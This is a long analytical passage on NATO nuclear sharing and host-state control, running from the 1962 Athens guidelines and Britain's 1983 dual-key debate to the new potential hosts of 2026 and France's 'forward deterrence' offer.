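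States have not agreed on whether nuclear sharing complies with the treaty. In 1975 the treaty's first review conference declared that all parties had faithfully observed both articles, although the United States and the Soviet Union were openly keeping nuclear weapons in allied countries. Yugoslavia recorded its reservations, and other states have objected at later conferences. In 2015 Russia called NATO's arrangements a blatant violation. When Russia began placing its own nuclear weapons in Belarus in 2023, President Putin said that the United States had done the same for decades and that Russia was not breaking its obligations.

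Hood is much more definite about war. The treaty contains no wartime exception, and a state that believes extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests must give three months' notice before withdrawing. She also cites the 1985 review conference, which spoke of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances", though this is weaker evidence because it does not mention war. According to Alberque, Rusk and Gromyko had agreed in 1966 that the treaty would not deal with control of the weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off", but they did not put this in the text.

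If Hood is right, the United States could lawfully keep bombs at an allied base but could not hand them over for the missions allied crews train to fly. The US government could reply that a president who releases one bomb for one mission keeps control of it. But its 1967 statement implied that a transfer might take place once the allies went to war, and Chet Holifield had already argued in Congress that American possession ended at take-off.

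Hood advises opponents of sharing to rely instead on Article VI, which requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. She argues that the NATO states should have started giving up sharing by now, and that Russia and Belarus moved in the wrong direction by starting it. Her argument avoids the dispute over the word "transfer", but Article VI does not mention sharing or set a timetable, and the nuclear-weapon states have used its vague wording to justify their slow progress on disarmament.

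## What influence consultation gave the host states, 1962–1991

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left America's NATO allies free to discuss nuclear plans with Washington but not to own a share of the warheads. The host states' influence in these discussions depended on what they were trying to change. Between 1962 and 1991 they altered NATO's plans for using nuclear weapons to some extent, and they had more success in deciding which weapons came to Europe. If war came, though, most of them had only a US president's promise to consult them. It was therefore too simple to say that the discussions gave the allies a real role in nuclear policy, as American officials did, or that they made the allies feel involved but gave them no power, as critics did.

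### From the Athens guidelines to the Nuclear Planning Group

By May 1962 the United States had about 5,000 nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. The European allies wanted some control over them and a guarantee that Washington would not reduce their number on its own, according to The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1962). NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, drafted guidelines after talks in London and Washington, and ministers approved them in Athens that month.

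The United States and Britain would not consult the allies after an "unmistakable" Soviet nuclear attack on Western Europe, but they would after a conventional attack or a smaller nuclear one. They also promised to consult before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, "if time permits", which the National Security Archive calls the usual loophole. The condition was hard to avoid when missiles could arrive within minutes, but it let the US president judge whether there was time. Stikker also suggested that a small group of allies might exercise political control over NATO's nuclear weapons, but few governments were interested.

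The guidelines did promise the allies more information, which they needed to argue about plans. Robert McNamara built on this with the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), which NATO set up in December 1966 as the plan for a jointly owned fleet faded. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and smaller members took turns until 1979. *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*, a blog post, dates the group's first ministerial communiqué to 6 April 1967 and lists nuclear demolition charges and the battlefield use of nuclear weapons among the group's later topics.

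In late 1968 the Canadian and European members of the group proposed a firmer procedure for consulting them before the use of nuclear weapons. The American ambassador to NATO, Harlan Cleveland, replied in January 1969 that "consultation is Presidential business". He welcomed advice and thought some allies' views should carry special weight, but said the nuclear powers would make the final decision.

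The allies had more success in shaping the content of the plans. British and West German ministers led the drafting of guidelines on NATO's first use of nuclear weapons, which the alliance adopted in late 1969. A nuclear battle on West German territory might destroy the country it was meant to save, but waiting too long might let Soviet forces overrun it. The guidelines favoured a limited first strike, meant more to persuade Moscow to stop than to win the battle. They did not settle what NATO would do if Moscow kept going, and the allies failed to agree on that in the 1970s.

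Ministers approved new nuclear guidelines at Gleneagles, Scotland, in October 1986. NATO kept the text secret, but by most accounts it put more weight on striking the attacker's own territory, including the Soviet Union, and less on striking the battlefield in Germany. This was a substantial gain for West Germany if the guidelines were followed, but they could not bind a US president, who could also decide not to use nuclear weapons at all.

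### Private promises about a decision in war

Britain had been seeking a stronger promise since the Korean War. In December 1950 President Truman told the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would consult London before using the atomic bomb, unless the United States was under attack, but he refused to put this in writing. *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones 2011) describes how British governments pressed for a formal agreement on prior consultation while the American government was determined to keep the decision to itself.

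Britain and the United States agreed in 1952 that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision, "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Later leaders extended the understanding to new weapons. In 1960, during talks on basing American missile submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland, Harold Macmillan wanted a joint decision on any launch within 100 miles of Britain. President Eisenhower agreed to ask for consent only for launches inside British territorial waters.

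By the end of the 1960s Washington had made four main promises about consultation, all of them with exceptions:

| Ally | What Washington promised | Main exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | a joint decision on using American bases there (1952) | "circumstances prevailing at the time" |
| All NATO members | consultation before nuclear use anywhere (1962) | too little time |
| Canada | a joint decision to declare the alert that freed NORAD to use nuclear weapons (1965) | NORAD's commander could act alone in an emergency |
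| West Germany | consultation before "selective" use of weapons based there (1968) | all-out nuclear war |

Canada's agreement shows that consultation could be useful even without a firm veto. While negotiating it, Canadian officials learned a closely guarded US secret, that the president had authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies. Lester Pearson then approved matching authority for NORAD. But in July 1965, during the same negotiations, his diplomats found that the US Air Force had moved nuclear weapons to Goose Bay in Labrador, after Washington had said it had no immediate plans to do so.

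By late 1964 the American nuclear weapons in West Germany had more than 5,000 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, and the United States could use them without asking the West German government. In late 1967 that government proposed that any limited use of these weapons should need its consent. The letters that President Johnson and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger exchanged in September 1968 provided only for consultation, with a hotline between the two governments.

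Washington kept these understandings secret from other allies so that those allies would not ask for the same. Britain and West Germany did not know about each other's until 1969, when the German defence minister, Helmut Schmidt, told his British counterpart, Denis Healey, about West Germany's. The disclosure alarmed the Americans. In 1965 Johnson agreed that American nuclear depth charges stored in Britain for the Dutch navy could be released only by a joint American and British decision. The Dutch were to use the weapons, but American officials decided not to tell them about the basic understanding with Britain.

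Some host states had no promise of consultation of their own. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) describes a Kennedy-era document covering weapons in countries whose governments Washington thought it did not need to consult.

No president ever decided to use these weapons, so it is impossible to know how reliably presidents would have kept their promises to consult. A president with several hours to spare would probably have consulted the allies, because breaking a promise would have endangered the alliance. But every promise in the table allowed him to skip consultation in a surprise attack.

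### Which weapons came, and on what terms

A host's consent mattered more before the weapons arrived. Once they were there, the United States could move them as it chose, as it did when Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974. American custodians were then guarding nuclear weapons for Greece and Turkey, allies that might soon be at war with each other. The custodians reportedly took the bombs off both countries' alert aircraft and put them in storage. Custody worked as it was meant to under American law, and neither host had a say. Both countries went on hosting American weapons.

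In the neutron bomb affair of 1978, consultation let West Germany set terms for accepting a weapon but not make the United States build it. The weapon was a small warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while causing less blast damage than other nuclear weapons. President Carter did not want to produce it unless European governments said they would accept it. Schmidt, by then chancellor, faced strong opposition in his own party but agreed on certain conditions, including that West Germany not be the only country on the continent to take the weapon. Carter postponed production anyway in April 1978, after Schmidt had used some of his political standing to back a weapon that West Germany never received.

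The Europeans had more influence over the missiles that NATO approved in December 1979. Schmidt had warned in 1977 that nothing in Europe balanced the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles. NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles, with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles in five countries. It also offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons, an offer that mattered to European governments that had to defend the missiles at home.

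West Germany again insisted that at least one other European country take the missiles on similar terms, so Italy's agreement mattered. The Netherlands delayed its decision until 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish such weapons before its 48 missiles could be delivered. Hosts had less influence over the US–Soviet talks. Britain was to take 160 of the cruise missiles, but according to Barton's *"The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies"?*, it supported an allied negotiating position that it had deep misgivings about from the start.

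### Britain declines a second key, 1983

American crews would operate the cruise missiles in Britain and drive them out of their bases in a crisis, and no British officer would have a key. The Thors, the only earlier American missiles based on British land, had needed a British officer's key to launch, so members of several parties asked why the new missiles did not.

Alan Clark, a Conservative, told the House of Commons that an understanding made for bombers thirty years earlier was "wholly inappropriate" for missiles that could be scattered across the country. About 35 Conservatives signed a motion calling for a dual key before Clark was persuaded to withdraw it. David Owen, a former Labour foreign secretary who had left the party to help found the Social Democratic Party, argued that a dual key would win public support for the missiles, as Macmillan's dual key had for Thor. He overstated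 the support for Thor, which Labour had opposed from the start. But the government did face public opposition to the cruise missiles. The Labour MP Frank Allaun cited figures of 54 per cent against them and 32 per cent in favour.

The defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, relied on the 1952 understanding, which he read to the Commons in February 1983. He said that it provided for a joint decision, with "no reference to consultation" (Hansard's *Cruise Missiles*). A month later Jack Straw, for Labour, asked whether a prime minister could tell a president just before firing, "You will not use that weapon". Heseltine replied that the Americans could not use their bases without the prime minister's agreement. He said the same agreement covered missiles that had left the bases, and that they could not leave without the prime minister's consent (Hansard).

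#### The £1 billion estimate

Heseltine said Britain could have had a dual key in 1979 but had decided against it because of the cost. The government argued that all dual-key systems required the host to own and operate the missiles. It estimated that 160 British-owned missiles would cost about £1 billion over ten years, or £6.25 million each. Hansard (1983) records that this covered the missiles, launchers, spares, and equipment for training and support, but not the pay of the British personnel who would operate them.

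The estimate did not cover the arrangement some critics were asking about. Lord Kennet asked the price of a British "finger on the safety catch", meaning a second key on missiles that the Americans still owned. The government told him in April that it had never worked out this cost, because the option considered in 1979 involved buying the missiles (Hansard). A lock and some British officers would surely have cost far less than £1 billion, if Washington had allowed them.

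Thor was also a weak precedent for requiring Britain to buy missiles in order to get a key. Lord Belstead, a Foreign Office minister, told Kennet that Britain had paid to own and operate the Thors, except for the cost of the American warhead guards (Hansard). But in 1958 ministers had told Parliament that the United States would pay for the missiles and Britain mainly for the sites. Britain owned the Thors and held a key, but it had not bought the missiles.

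When Clark asked in March whether the dual-key offer was still open, a minister said the question did not arise (Hansard). In April another member asked whether the offer had lapsed, been withdrawn or been declined, and was told that the government had "considered and rejected" the idea in 1979 (Hansard).

#### What ministers said in private

Margaret Thatcher and a few senior ministers discussed the question on 8 March. The minutes, in UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), record no discussion of the £1 billion. Their main objections concerned the alliance:

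- The missiles were meant to tie American strategic forces to Europe's defence, and a second key would make them a weaker deterrent.
- Asking for a key now would suggest that Britain wanted to restrain the United States, when the purpose had been to make sure that it would defend its allies.
- Washington might become less willing to help with Trident, the submarine missile Britain was buying.
- Italy, which was already pressing for some form of dual control, would press harder.
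- West Germany could not accept even an indirect share in controlling missiles that could reach the Soviet Union, and it had agreed to take them only if another European country did so on similar terms. A British key might therefore undo the whole 1979 decision.

The German objection was the strongest because it did not depend on guessing how Moscow would react to a second key. The first objection was close to one that Denzil Davies, a Labour spokesman, had already raised with Heseltine in the Commons. Davies asked whether British control of the missiles would not defeat the purpose of having American weapons under American control. The government was telling voters that Britain could stop a launch while hoping that Moscow would not count on Britain doing so.

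Ministers also discussed how much a British veto would matter. They thought a president was unlikely to ignore the understanding, partly because he could use the many other weapons under sole American control if he expected Britain to refuse. A British refusal would therefore not have kept the United States out of a nuclear war.

#### The agreement that replaced a key

Thatcher's government renegotiated the secret 1958 procedure for joint decisions, drawn up by Robert Murphy and Sir Patrick Dean, instead of seeking a key. On the day of the ministers' meeting, she told the Commons only that such arrangements were "reviewed from time to time" (Hansard).

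The hardest question was who could order the missiles off their bases. Britain wanted this to require a joint decision. The Americans saw moving the missiles as a way to protect them from attack, and thought a military commander should be able to order it at once. They agreed that the prime minister would normally have to approve the move, but that NATO's supreme commander could order it without asking if the missiles' survival was at stake. Ministers reasoned that Thatcher would have exercised her right of decision by giving him this authority in advance. The compromise made military sense, but it meant that Heseltine's public assurance about missiles leaving their bases was too strong.

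Ministers planned to hear of any missile dispersal from the RAF as well as from the Americans. Heseltine proposed adding about 200 men to the 220 RAF guards already agreed, and the guards would go wherever the missiles went. The RAF officer in charge was to report any dispersal to his own commander immediately, so that London could try to have the order changed. According to the UK Cabinet minutes of 28 March, the government would not tell the Americans about these instructions.

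At the earlier meeting, ministers had considered a stronger safeguard, under which an order to fire would not be valid until the prime minister's assent had reached the base through British channels. This would have been close to a second key, but it does not appear in the later minutes.

The Americans wanted British ministers to stop saying "joint control" and say only "joint decision", because they feared what other allies might ask for. The ministers wanted President Reagan to say publicly that no president would authorise the use of nuclear weapons based in Britain without the prime minister's consent. They told their negotiators not to rule out requesting a dual key if public pressure grew, which gave Washington a reason to help. In May Reagan told an interviewer that neither leader would act independently, and added, "This constitutes a sort of veto power, doesn't it?" (Burr 2021, *Concern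 About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*). By December Thatcher was writing that Reagan had made clear the arrangements were "tantamount to a veto" (Thatcher 1983).

Thatcher's version was firmer than Reagan's. Her government also declined to say how quickly the two leaders could reach a joint decision (Hansard). In October American forces invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, although Thatcher had urged Reagan not to. The invasion weakened her case that he would never act alone. The Commons nevertheless backed the deployment on 31 October by a majority of 144, and the missiles began to arrive in November.

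Britain had obtained a better procedure, a larger guard force and a useful public statement, and had persuaded the Americans to hold back missiles, warheads and launchers until November. But it still depended on the Americans to keep their word in a way it had not with Thor. Britain could probably have had a key in 1979, but it thought the terms too expensive. By 1983 it judged that asking for one would do more harm than going without.

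### West Germany's own missiles, 1987

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to a treaty abolishing their land-based missiles of intermediate range, including those NATO had approved in 1979. One obstacle was the West German air force's 72 older Pershing 1a missiles, whose warheads were in American custody. The Soviet Union wanted the missiles gone, but the United States replied that a treaty between two countries could not dispose of a third country's weapons.

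Chancellor Helmut Kohl at first wanted to keep the missiles. Some of his allies feared that without them West Germany would be left mostly with short-range weapons, which would explode on German soil. But the Free Democrats in his coalition wanted the treaty, and Kohl did not want Germany to be blamed for its failure. On 26 August he promised to dismantle the missiles once the two powers had carried out the treaty, which they signed in December.

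In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles in Turkey before asking either the Italian or the Turkish government. Owning the missiles helped Kohl because Washington could tell Moscow that the decision was his. It also helped him that the negotiations were public. Still, he was mainly choosing when and how to give the missiles up. The United States could have taken back the warheads at any time, and West Germany had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make its own.

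### Whether hosting prevented attacks or new arsenals

The cases cannot show whether American weapons in Europe made their hosts safer, because nobody knows what Moscow would have done if the weapons had not been there. Some political scientists have therefore compared many countries over several decades.

In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser examined military disputes between 1950 and 2000 to separate the effect of a defence pact with a nuclear power from the effect of hosting that power's weapons. Countries with such a pact were less likely to be attacked, but hosting the weapons did not seem to add any protection. If that is right, the weapons mainly reassured the host, since the pact already deterred attackers.

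However, a supplier tends to send weapons where it expects trouble. Suppose that, without American weapons, exposed countries would face a 20 per cent chance of attack over some period and safe ones 4 per cent. If the weapons go only to the exposed countries and halve their risk, hosts will still face a 10 per cent chance of attack, against 4 per cent for other countries. A simple comparison would wrongly suggest that the weapons had increased the risk. Researchers can adjust for dangers they can measure, such as a powerful neighbour, but not for everything a president knew when he chose where to put the weapons. The lack of an extra effect in these data is therefore weaker evidence than the effect of the pacts, although countries do not receive pacts at random either.

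Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This finding could exaggerate the effect of guarantees, because a country that already preferred to rely on an ally would be more likely both to accept a guarantee and to do without a bomb.

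South Korea shows that hosting nuclear weapons and having a guarantee might not be enough to reassure an ally. American nuclear weapons had been there since 1958, but the government still feared being abandoned, and it began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew a division of troops. It gave up the programme under American pressure, which worked largely because South Korea still needed the United States for its defence.

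## Nuclear sharing and French forward deterrence, 1991–2026

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush decided to bring home the US Army's nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from abroad. The last American nuclear weapons left South Korea around the end of that year, and in Europe Bush kept only bombs for aircraft. NATO then reduced the number of bombs. The United States removed them from Greece in 2001 and from Britain by about 2008, with little publicity. The terms for the remaining hosts stayed much as they had been since the 1960s. Allied aircraft would carry American bombs, and the United States would decide whether to use them. In March 2026 France offered European states a second arrangement, which gave them even less control over the weapons, and ten states accepted.

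### The bombs that remain

Outside analysts estimate that the United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs in Europe. They are B61-12s, the newest version of a bomb from the 1960s, with a guided tail and an adjustable yield of up to about 50 kilotons, about three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The known bases are Kleine Brogel in Belgium, Büchel in Germany, Volkel in the Netherlands, Ghedi and Aviano in Italy, and Incirlik in Turkey. These five countries also operate dual-capable aircraft, though Turkey has only a reserve role, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026).

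Britain may be a sixth host of American nuclear bombs. Höller (2026), in *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*, lists it as a host. Outside analysts had inferred from an American transport flight in July 2025 that bombs had returned to Lakenheath, but neither government has confirmed this.

The bombs are stored in vaults under the floors of hardened aircraft shelters, up to four to a vault. At the bases where only the host's air force would fly the mission, a small US Air Force unit keeps custody of the bombs and the host's troops guard the base. In 1962, an American inspector found a single custodian with a pistol beside each armed aircraft at a German base. NATO no longer keeps armed aircraft on alert, so anyone who wanted to take and use a bomb would have to overcome the guards, open the vault and defeat the bomb's coded lock. The arrangement now strongly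 favours preventing unauthorised use over readiness, the "never" side of the always/never dilemma. Crews rehearse the mission in an annual exercise called Steadfast Noon. *Strategic shift* (Felstead, 2026) described NATO as preparing for the exercise in October.

### Who must agree to a release

A NATO factsheet of February 2022 gives the political conditions for using the bombs. Together with what is known of American custody and the locks, they imply roughly this sequence:

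1. The Nuclear Planning Group, in which every member but France sits, gives explicit political approval.
2. The American president and the British prime minister authorise the mission.
3. The United States sends the order and the codes to its unit at the base, which unlocks the bomb and hands it over for loading.
4. The host's pilots fly to the target, while other allies' aircraft protect and support them.

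The host and the United States can each stop the process, but at different points:

| Step | If the host refuses | If the United States refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by the group | no approval, since NATO decides by consensus | no approval |
| Authorisation by the two leaders | the host has no part in this step | no release |
| Handing over the bomb | the host can withhold its aircraft and crews | the bomb stays in the vault |
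| Flight | the host can order its pilots to stay on the ground or turn back | the custodians have already given up the bomb |

An ally's aircraft can use American nuclear weapons only with permission from both that ally and Washington, according to *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. But the ally's veto covers only its own aircraft, crews and territory, so a US president could still use American bombers or submarines outside the NATO procedure.

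Conversely, if all the other members of the group wanted to use the bombs and the US president did not, the bombs would stay in their vaults. In a factsheet, NATO describes the arrangement as sharing the nuclear mission and the political responsibility for it, and adds that it is "not the sharing of nuclear weapons". That is accurate, but NATO also refers to "collective decision-making" in the factsheet, which could suggest that the allies can decide to use a bomb.

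On paper, the procedure lets the British prime minister stop a Dutch pilot from dropping a nuclear bomb, even though the bomb is American. NATO does not explain why the prime minister has this power, and nobody knows whether a US president would wait for a British answer in a war.

### Germany keeps its role, and Britain returns

Among the present hosts, Germany made the most serious attempt to end its role. In 2009 a new coalition promised to seek the removal of the American bombs, largely because its foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, wanted them gone, and in March 2010 the German parliament backed the aim with a large cross-party majority. Germany could have acted alone, by ending its pilots' training for the nuclear role or by retiring its ageing Tornado aircraft without a nuclear-capable successor, but it sought agreement within NATO. Members closer to Russia wanted the bombs to stay,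 and in 2012 the alliance decided to leave its nuclear posture unchanged.

The debate resumed in 2020, when Rolf Mützenich, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, called for the removal of the American bombs from Germany. Supporters of sharing replied that Germany would lose influence over NATO's plans. This was only partly convincing, because countries that host no bombs also sit in the Nuclear Planning Group. A host probably does get more attention there, because it has a contribution it could withdraw. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 largely ended the debate. Within weeks the government of Olaf Scholz, himself a Social Democrat, announced that it would buy American F-35 fighters to take over the Tornados' nuclear role.

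Britain chose to rejoin NATO's nuclear air mission in June 2025, when the government said it would buy twelve F-35As to carry American bombs. Its only nuclear weapons had been on submarines since the Royal Air Force retired its last British nuclear bombs in 1998. Britain can already fire its own Trident missiles without American permission, so it loses little by accepting an American veto over the bombs those aircraft carry. In the 1960s it similarly phased American bombs out of its strategic force but went on carrying them for NATO.

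### The coup attempt at Incirlik

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base refuelled fighters flown by the plotters. The government closed the airspace around the base, cut off its outside electricity, and then arrested its Turkish commander. The Americans ran their part of the base on generators for about a week. Outside analysts believed at the time that about 50 American nuclear bombs were in the vaults there.

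No evidence has emerged that anyone tried to reach the bombs. The Turkish commander had no codes and no authority over the custodians, so his arrest did not affect who could release a bomb. In that sense the safeguards worked, or at least nobody tested them. But this was the kind of "Colonel's Revolt" in a host country that Chet Holifield had worried about in the early 1960s, and it happened at a base with nuclear weapons.

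The episode also showed how much the supplier depends on the host. The custodians relied on Turkey for electricity, the outer guard and access to airspace. They could have held the vaults for some time, but flying the bombs out during those days would have required Turkish consent or a fight. In October 2019, when Turkey attacked Kurdish forces in Syria that the United States had supported, American officials reportedly reviewed plans for removing the bombs, but the United States left them in place. A month earlier, Erdoğan had complained that other countries had nuclear missiles while Turkey was not supposed to, which suggests that hosting American bombs had not satisfied him.

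### The fear of an American off switch

In March 2025 President Trump briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it. Politicians and commentators in several allied countries then asked whether Washington could disable the F-35s it had sold them. Some spoke of a "kill switch", a hidden command that would ground the aircraft remotely. Portugal's defence minister cited doubts about American predictability when he discussed the country's next fighter, and Canada ordered a review of its F-35 purchase.

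Nobody produced evidence of such a switch. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that one existed, and Belgium's defence chief said that the aircraft was not remote-controlled. These denials are somewhat credible, because a hidden switch would also be a weakness that an enemy might find in America's own F-35s. But most buyers cannot inspect all of the aircraft's software, so the denials do not fully settle the matter.

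Nobody disputed that the buyers depended on American support. The F-35 needs American software updates, spare parts from a shared pool, and regularly revised data files that help it recognise enemy radars. If the United States stopped supplying them, the aircraft would probably keep flying at first but become less useful over the following weeks and months. Britain's Thor and Trident missiles have depended on American support in a similar way.

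A switch that let the United States disable a host's F-35s would change almost nothing for the nuclear mission, because a president could already prevent a nuclear strike by keeping the American bomb locked. The switch would matter much more in a conventional war that the host had to fight without American help. But hosts that buy the F-35 now depend on the United States for the aircraft as well as the bomb, even though the host was supposed to control the aircraft.

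### New hosts and a changed law in 2026

In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that American officials were discussing within NATO whether to place dual-capable aircraft in more countries. Its sources said that Poland and the Baltic states had shown the most interest, though one source said that no agreement was imminent, according to Höller. Two of the sources thought the United States wanted to show that its nuclear commitment still held while it pushed Europe to take over more of the conventional defence. Poland and Lithuania soon confirmed that they were discussing their part in nuclear deterrence with the United States.

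On 18 June the Nuclear Planning Group published its first statement in 19 years, according to LRT's *NATO breaks 19-year silence on nuclear deterrence as allies pledge modernisation* (2026). The ministers agreed to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning, as NATO (2026) reported, but they announced no new hosts. The same day the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and told the allies that the United States would pay less into NATO's budget if others did not spend enough.

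A Polish base would bring the bombs closer to Russia and tie the United States more visibly to Poland's defence, as Turkish ministers once hoped the Jupiters would do for Turkey. It would also make the bombs easier for Russia to attack. If the usual terms applied, Poland would gain a veto over the use of its own aircraft but no assured access to the bombs. Research on past hosts gives little reason to expect the bombs to deter Russia much more than the alliance already does, though they might reassure Poles.

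On 17 June, Finland's parliament voted to lift the Nuclear Energy Act's ban on nuclear weapons in the country. The defence ministry had said in March that the aim was to remove legal barriers to defending Finland as part of NATO. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, warned that Finland would threaten Russia if it hosted nuclear weapons. President Alexander Stubb later said that Finland had no plans to host them in peacetime.

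The old ban ruled out nuclear weapons in advance, whereas a Finnish government can now decide when the question arises, and can still refuse. Canada had neither an agreement nor prepared bases when the Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, which shows why a government might want to settle such matters early. But the vote removed only the legal obstacle, and any practical preparations would still take time.

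### What Macron offered

In a speech on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would add to its estimated 290 warheads and stop publishing the total. He also offered European partners what he called *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. They could take part in French nuclear exercises, discuss threats and escalation with France, and receive French nuclear-capable aircraft on their territory for limited periods.

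Macron said there would be "no sharing in the ultimate decision", nor in planning or carrying it out, because these belonged only to the French president (Breaking Defense, 2026). France would use its weapons to protect its vital interests, and he said the survival of its closest partners could hardly be at risk without affecting those interests. But France alone would judge when that was so, and he thought a "rigid guarantee" would be imprudent. For these reasons, Fayet (2026) concludes in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen* that he did not offer a French nuclear umbrella. She notes that France had given its vital interests a European dimension as early as 1972.

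French officials told Fayet that France might send a Rafale fighter with a nuclear weapon to an ally in a crisis, but planned no permanent storage abroad and no local chain of command. Several newspapers, however, reported that France would station nuclear weapons abroad. France would not have to give up its rule against flying with nuclear weapons in peacetime, so the nuclear-capable Rafale that visited the German base at Nörvenich in July presumably carried none.

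The offer also helps France. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity* names strategic depth as the first objective, which France could gain by dispersing its nuclear aircraft to partner countries so that an enemy has to account for more locations. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) adds the aim of preventing proliferation. The Americans had the same aim for their multilateral fleet in the 1960s.

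The two arrangements compare as follows:

| Power | American bombs under NATO sharing | French forward deterrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possession | American custodians, permanently on the host's base | French forces, with only temporary visits abroad |
| Veto | the host can withhold its aircraft, crews and base | the partner can refuse visits and support, but cannot stop a launch from France |
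| Assured access | none | none |
| Withdrawal | the United States can remove the bombs | France can fly its aircraft home |
| Say in the plans | joint discussion in the Nuclear Planning Group | separate talks with Paris, which keeps nuclear planning to itself |

*Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026), a commentary in War on the Rocks, points out that NATO's hosts train their own pilots to deliver American bombs, while only French crews would deliver French missiles. It warns that allied forces may lose a valuable way of learning about nuclear operations. A partner also has no veto over a French strike, because France does not need the partner's pilots.

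### Ten partners in ten separate groups

Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark accepted the French proposal in March. Norway joined in May and Finland in September. Italy declined. It hosts American nuclear bombs, but so do Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, which all joined, so hosting them cannot fully explain Italy's decision. The three Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, were not among the ten, although the Lithuanian and Latvian presidents had discussed the proposal with each other in March.

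France talks to each partner in a separate steering group. It announced the German group on the day of the speech, with a promise that German conventional forces would take part in French nuclear exercises that year, according to Euronews (2026). The Belgian group first met on 25 September and the Dutch one on 14 October. France has not brought the ten partners together, so their defence officials call each other to compare what France has told them. NATO's members, by contrast, hear the American position together. Separate talks help France offer each country something different, but they make it harder for the partners to press for anything jointly.

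The most advanced exercise so far, Rummy, involved Britain. On 20 and 21 October 2026, French Rafales from Saint-Dizier simulated a nuclear strike over the Mediterranean while British Typhoons practised protecting them from enemy fighters. Defence24's *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow* describes it as the two countries' first joint airborne exercise of this kind. France had usually provided its own escorts. At a later meeting of their steering group, the two governments said that anyone who threatened the vital interests of either would face the combined strength of both forces, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under North*. Britain can back this statement with its own nuclear weapons, which the other nine partners do not have.

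If French plans came to rely on allied escorts, tankers or airfields, the partners would gain a little influence because they could withhold them. But France still has its own aircraft, and its submarines can fire without allied help. Some of the planned conventional cooperation is also far from ready. Fayet found that a joint Franco-German early-warning project had barely begun, and by July the two countries' plan for a common fighter had collapsed (Höller 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*).

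In early December the Netherlands and Denmark each signed a framework for cooperation with France. The Danish government had set firm limits in March. According to *Denmark Seeks a Nuclear Deal With France* (Teige, 2026), every activity would need a separate Danish decision, with parliament involved where appropriate, and Denmark would keep its peacetime ban on stationing nuclear weapons. The cooperation excludes Greenland and the Faroe Islands, even though American pressure over Greenland is one of Denmark's reasons to doubt the United States. Denmark therefore controls what happens on its own territory, but it has no control over a French launch.

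### Why accept another supplier without a key?

A minister in one partner country joked to the Wall Street Journal that the French would let allies take part in their deterrence "as much as the Americans". That overstated the French offer, since the Americans at least train allied pilots. In public, the partners' leaders have mostly described aims more modest than a key to French weapons or a written promise from France, though states that worry about an American refusal might be expected to ask for one or the other.

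- **Finland:** Stubb said it would be useful to receive information and be involved, and that the plans would create a dilemma for Russia. He expected the process to take 10 to 15 years.
- **Norway:** The foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that the French plan replaced nothing and supplemented the American guarantee.
- **Germany:** Chancellor Friedrich Merz likewise said that it complemented NATO's nuclear sharing, which Germany would continue.
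- **Denmark:** Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen expected joint exercises and better access to intelligence, according to The Brussels Times' *Denmark and France announce nuclear deterrence pact*.
- **The Netherlands:** Prime Minister Rob Jetten stressed the importance of cooperation on nuclear deterrence, including at sea, according to Anews' *France, Netherlands sign defense agreement on deterrence* (2026).

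These answers make sense if the partners want a second supplier in addition to the first. Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend some ally, and a 20 per cent chance that France would. If the two decisions were independent, the chance that at least one of them would respond is

*1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6, or 60 per cent.*

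The figures are invented, but the point holds for any other figures. Two suppliers that can each act alone resemble a missile that either of two keys can launch. An attacker has to worry about both, so the ally is safer even though it holds neither key. But their decisions would probably not be independent. If France would fire only when it was sure of American support, the chance of a response would stay at 50 per cent. France's force is also much smaller, so its response would be less of a threat.

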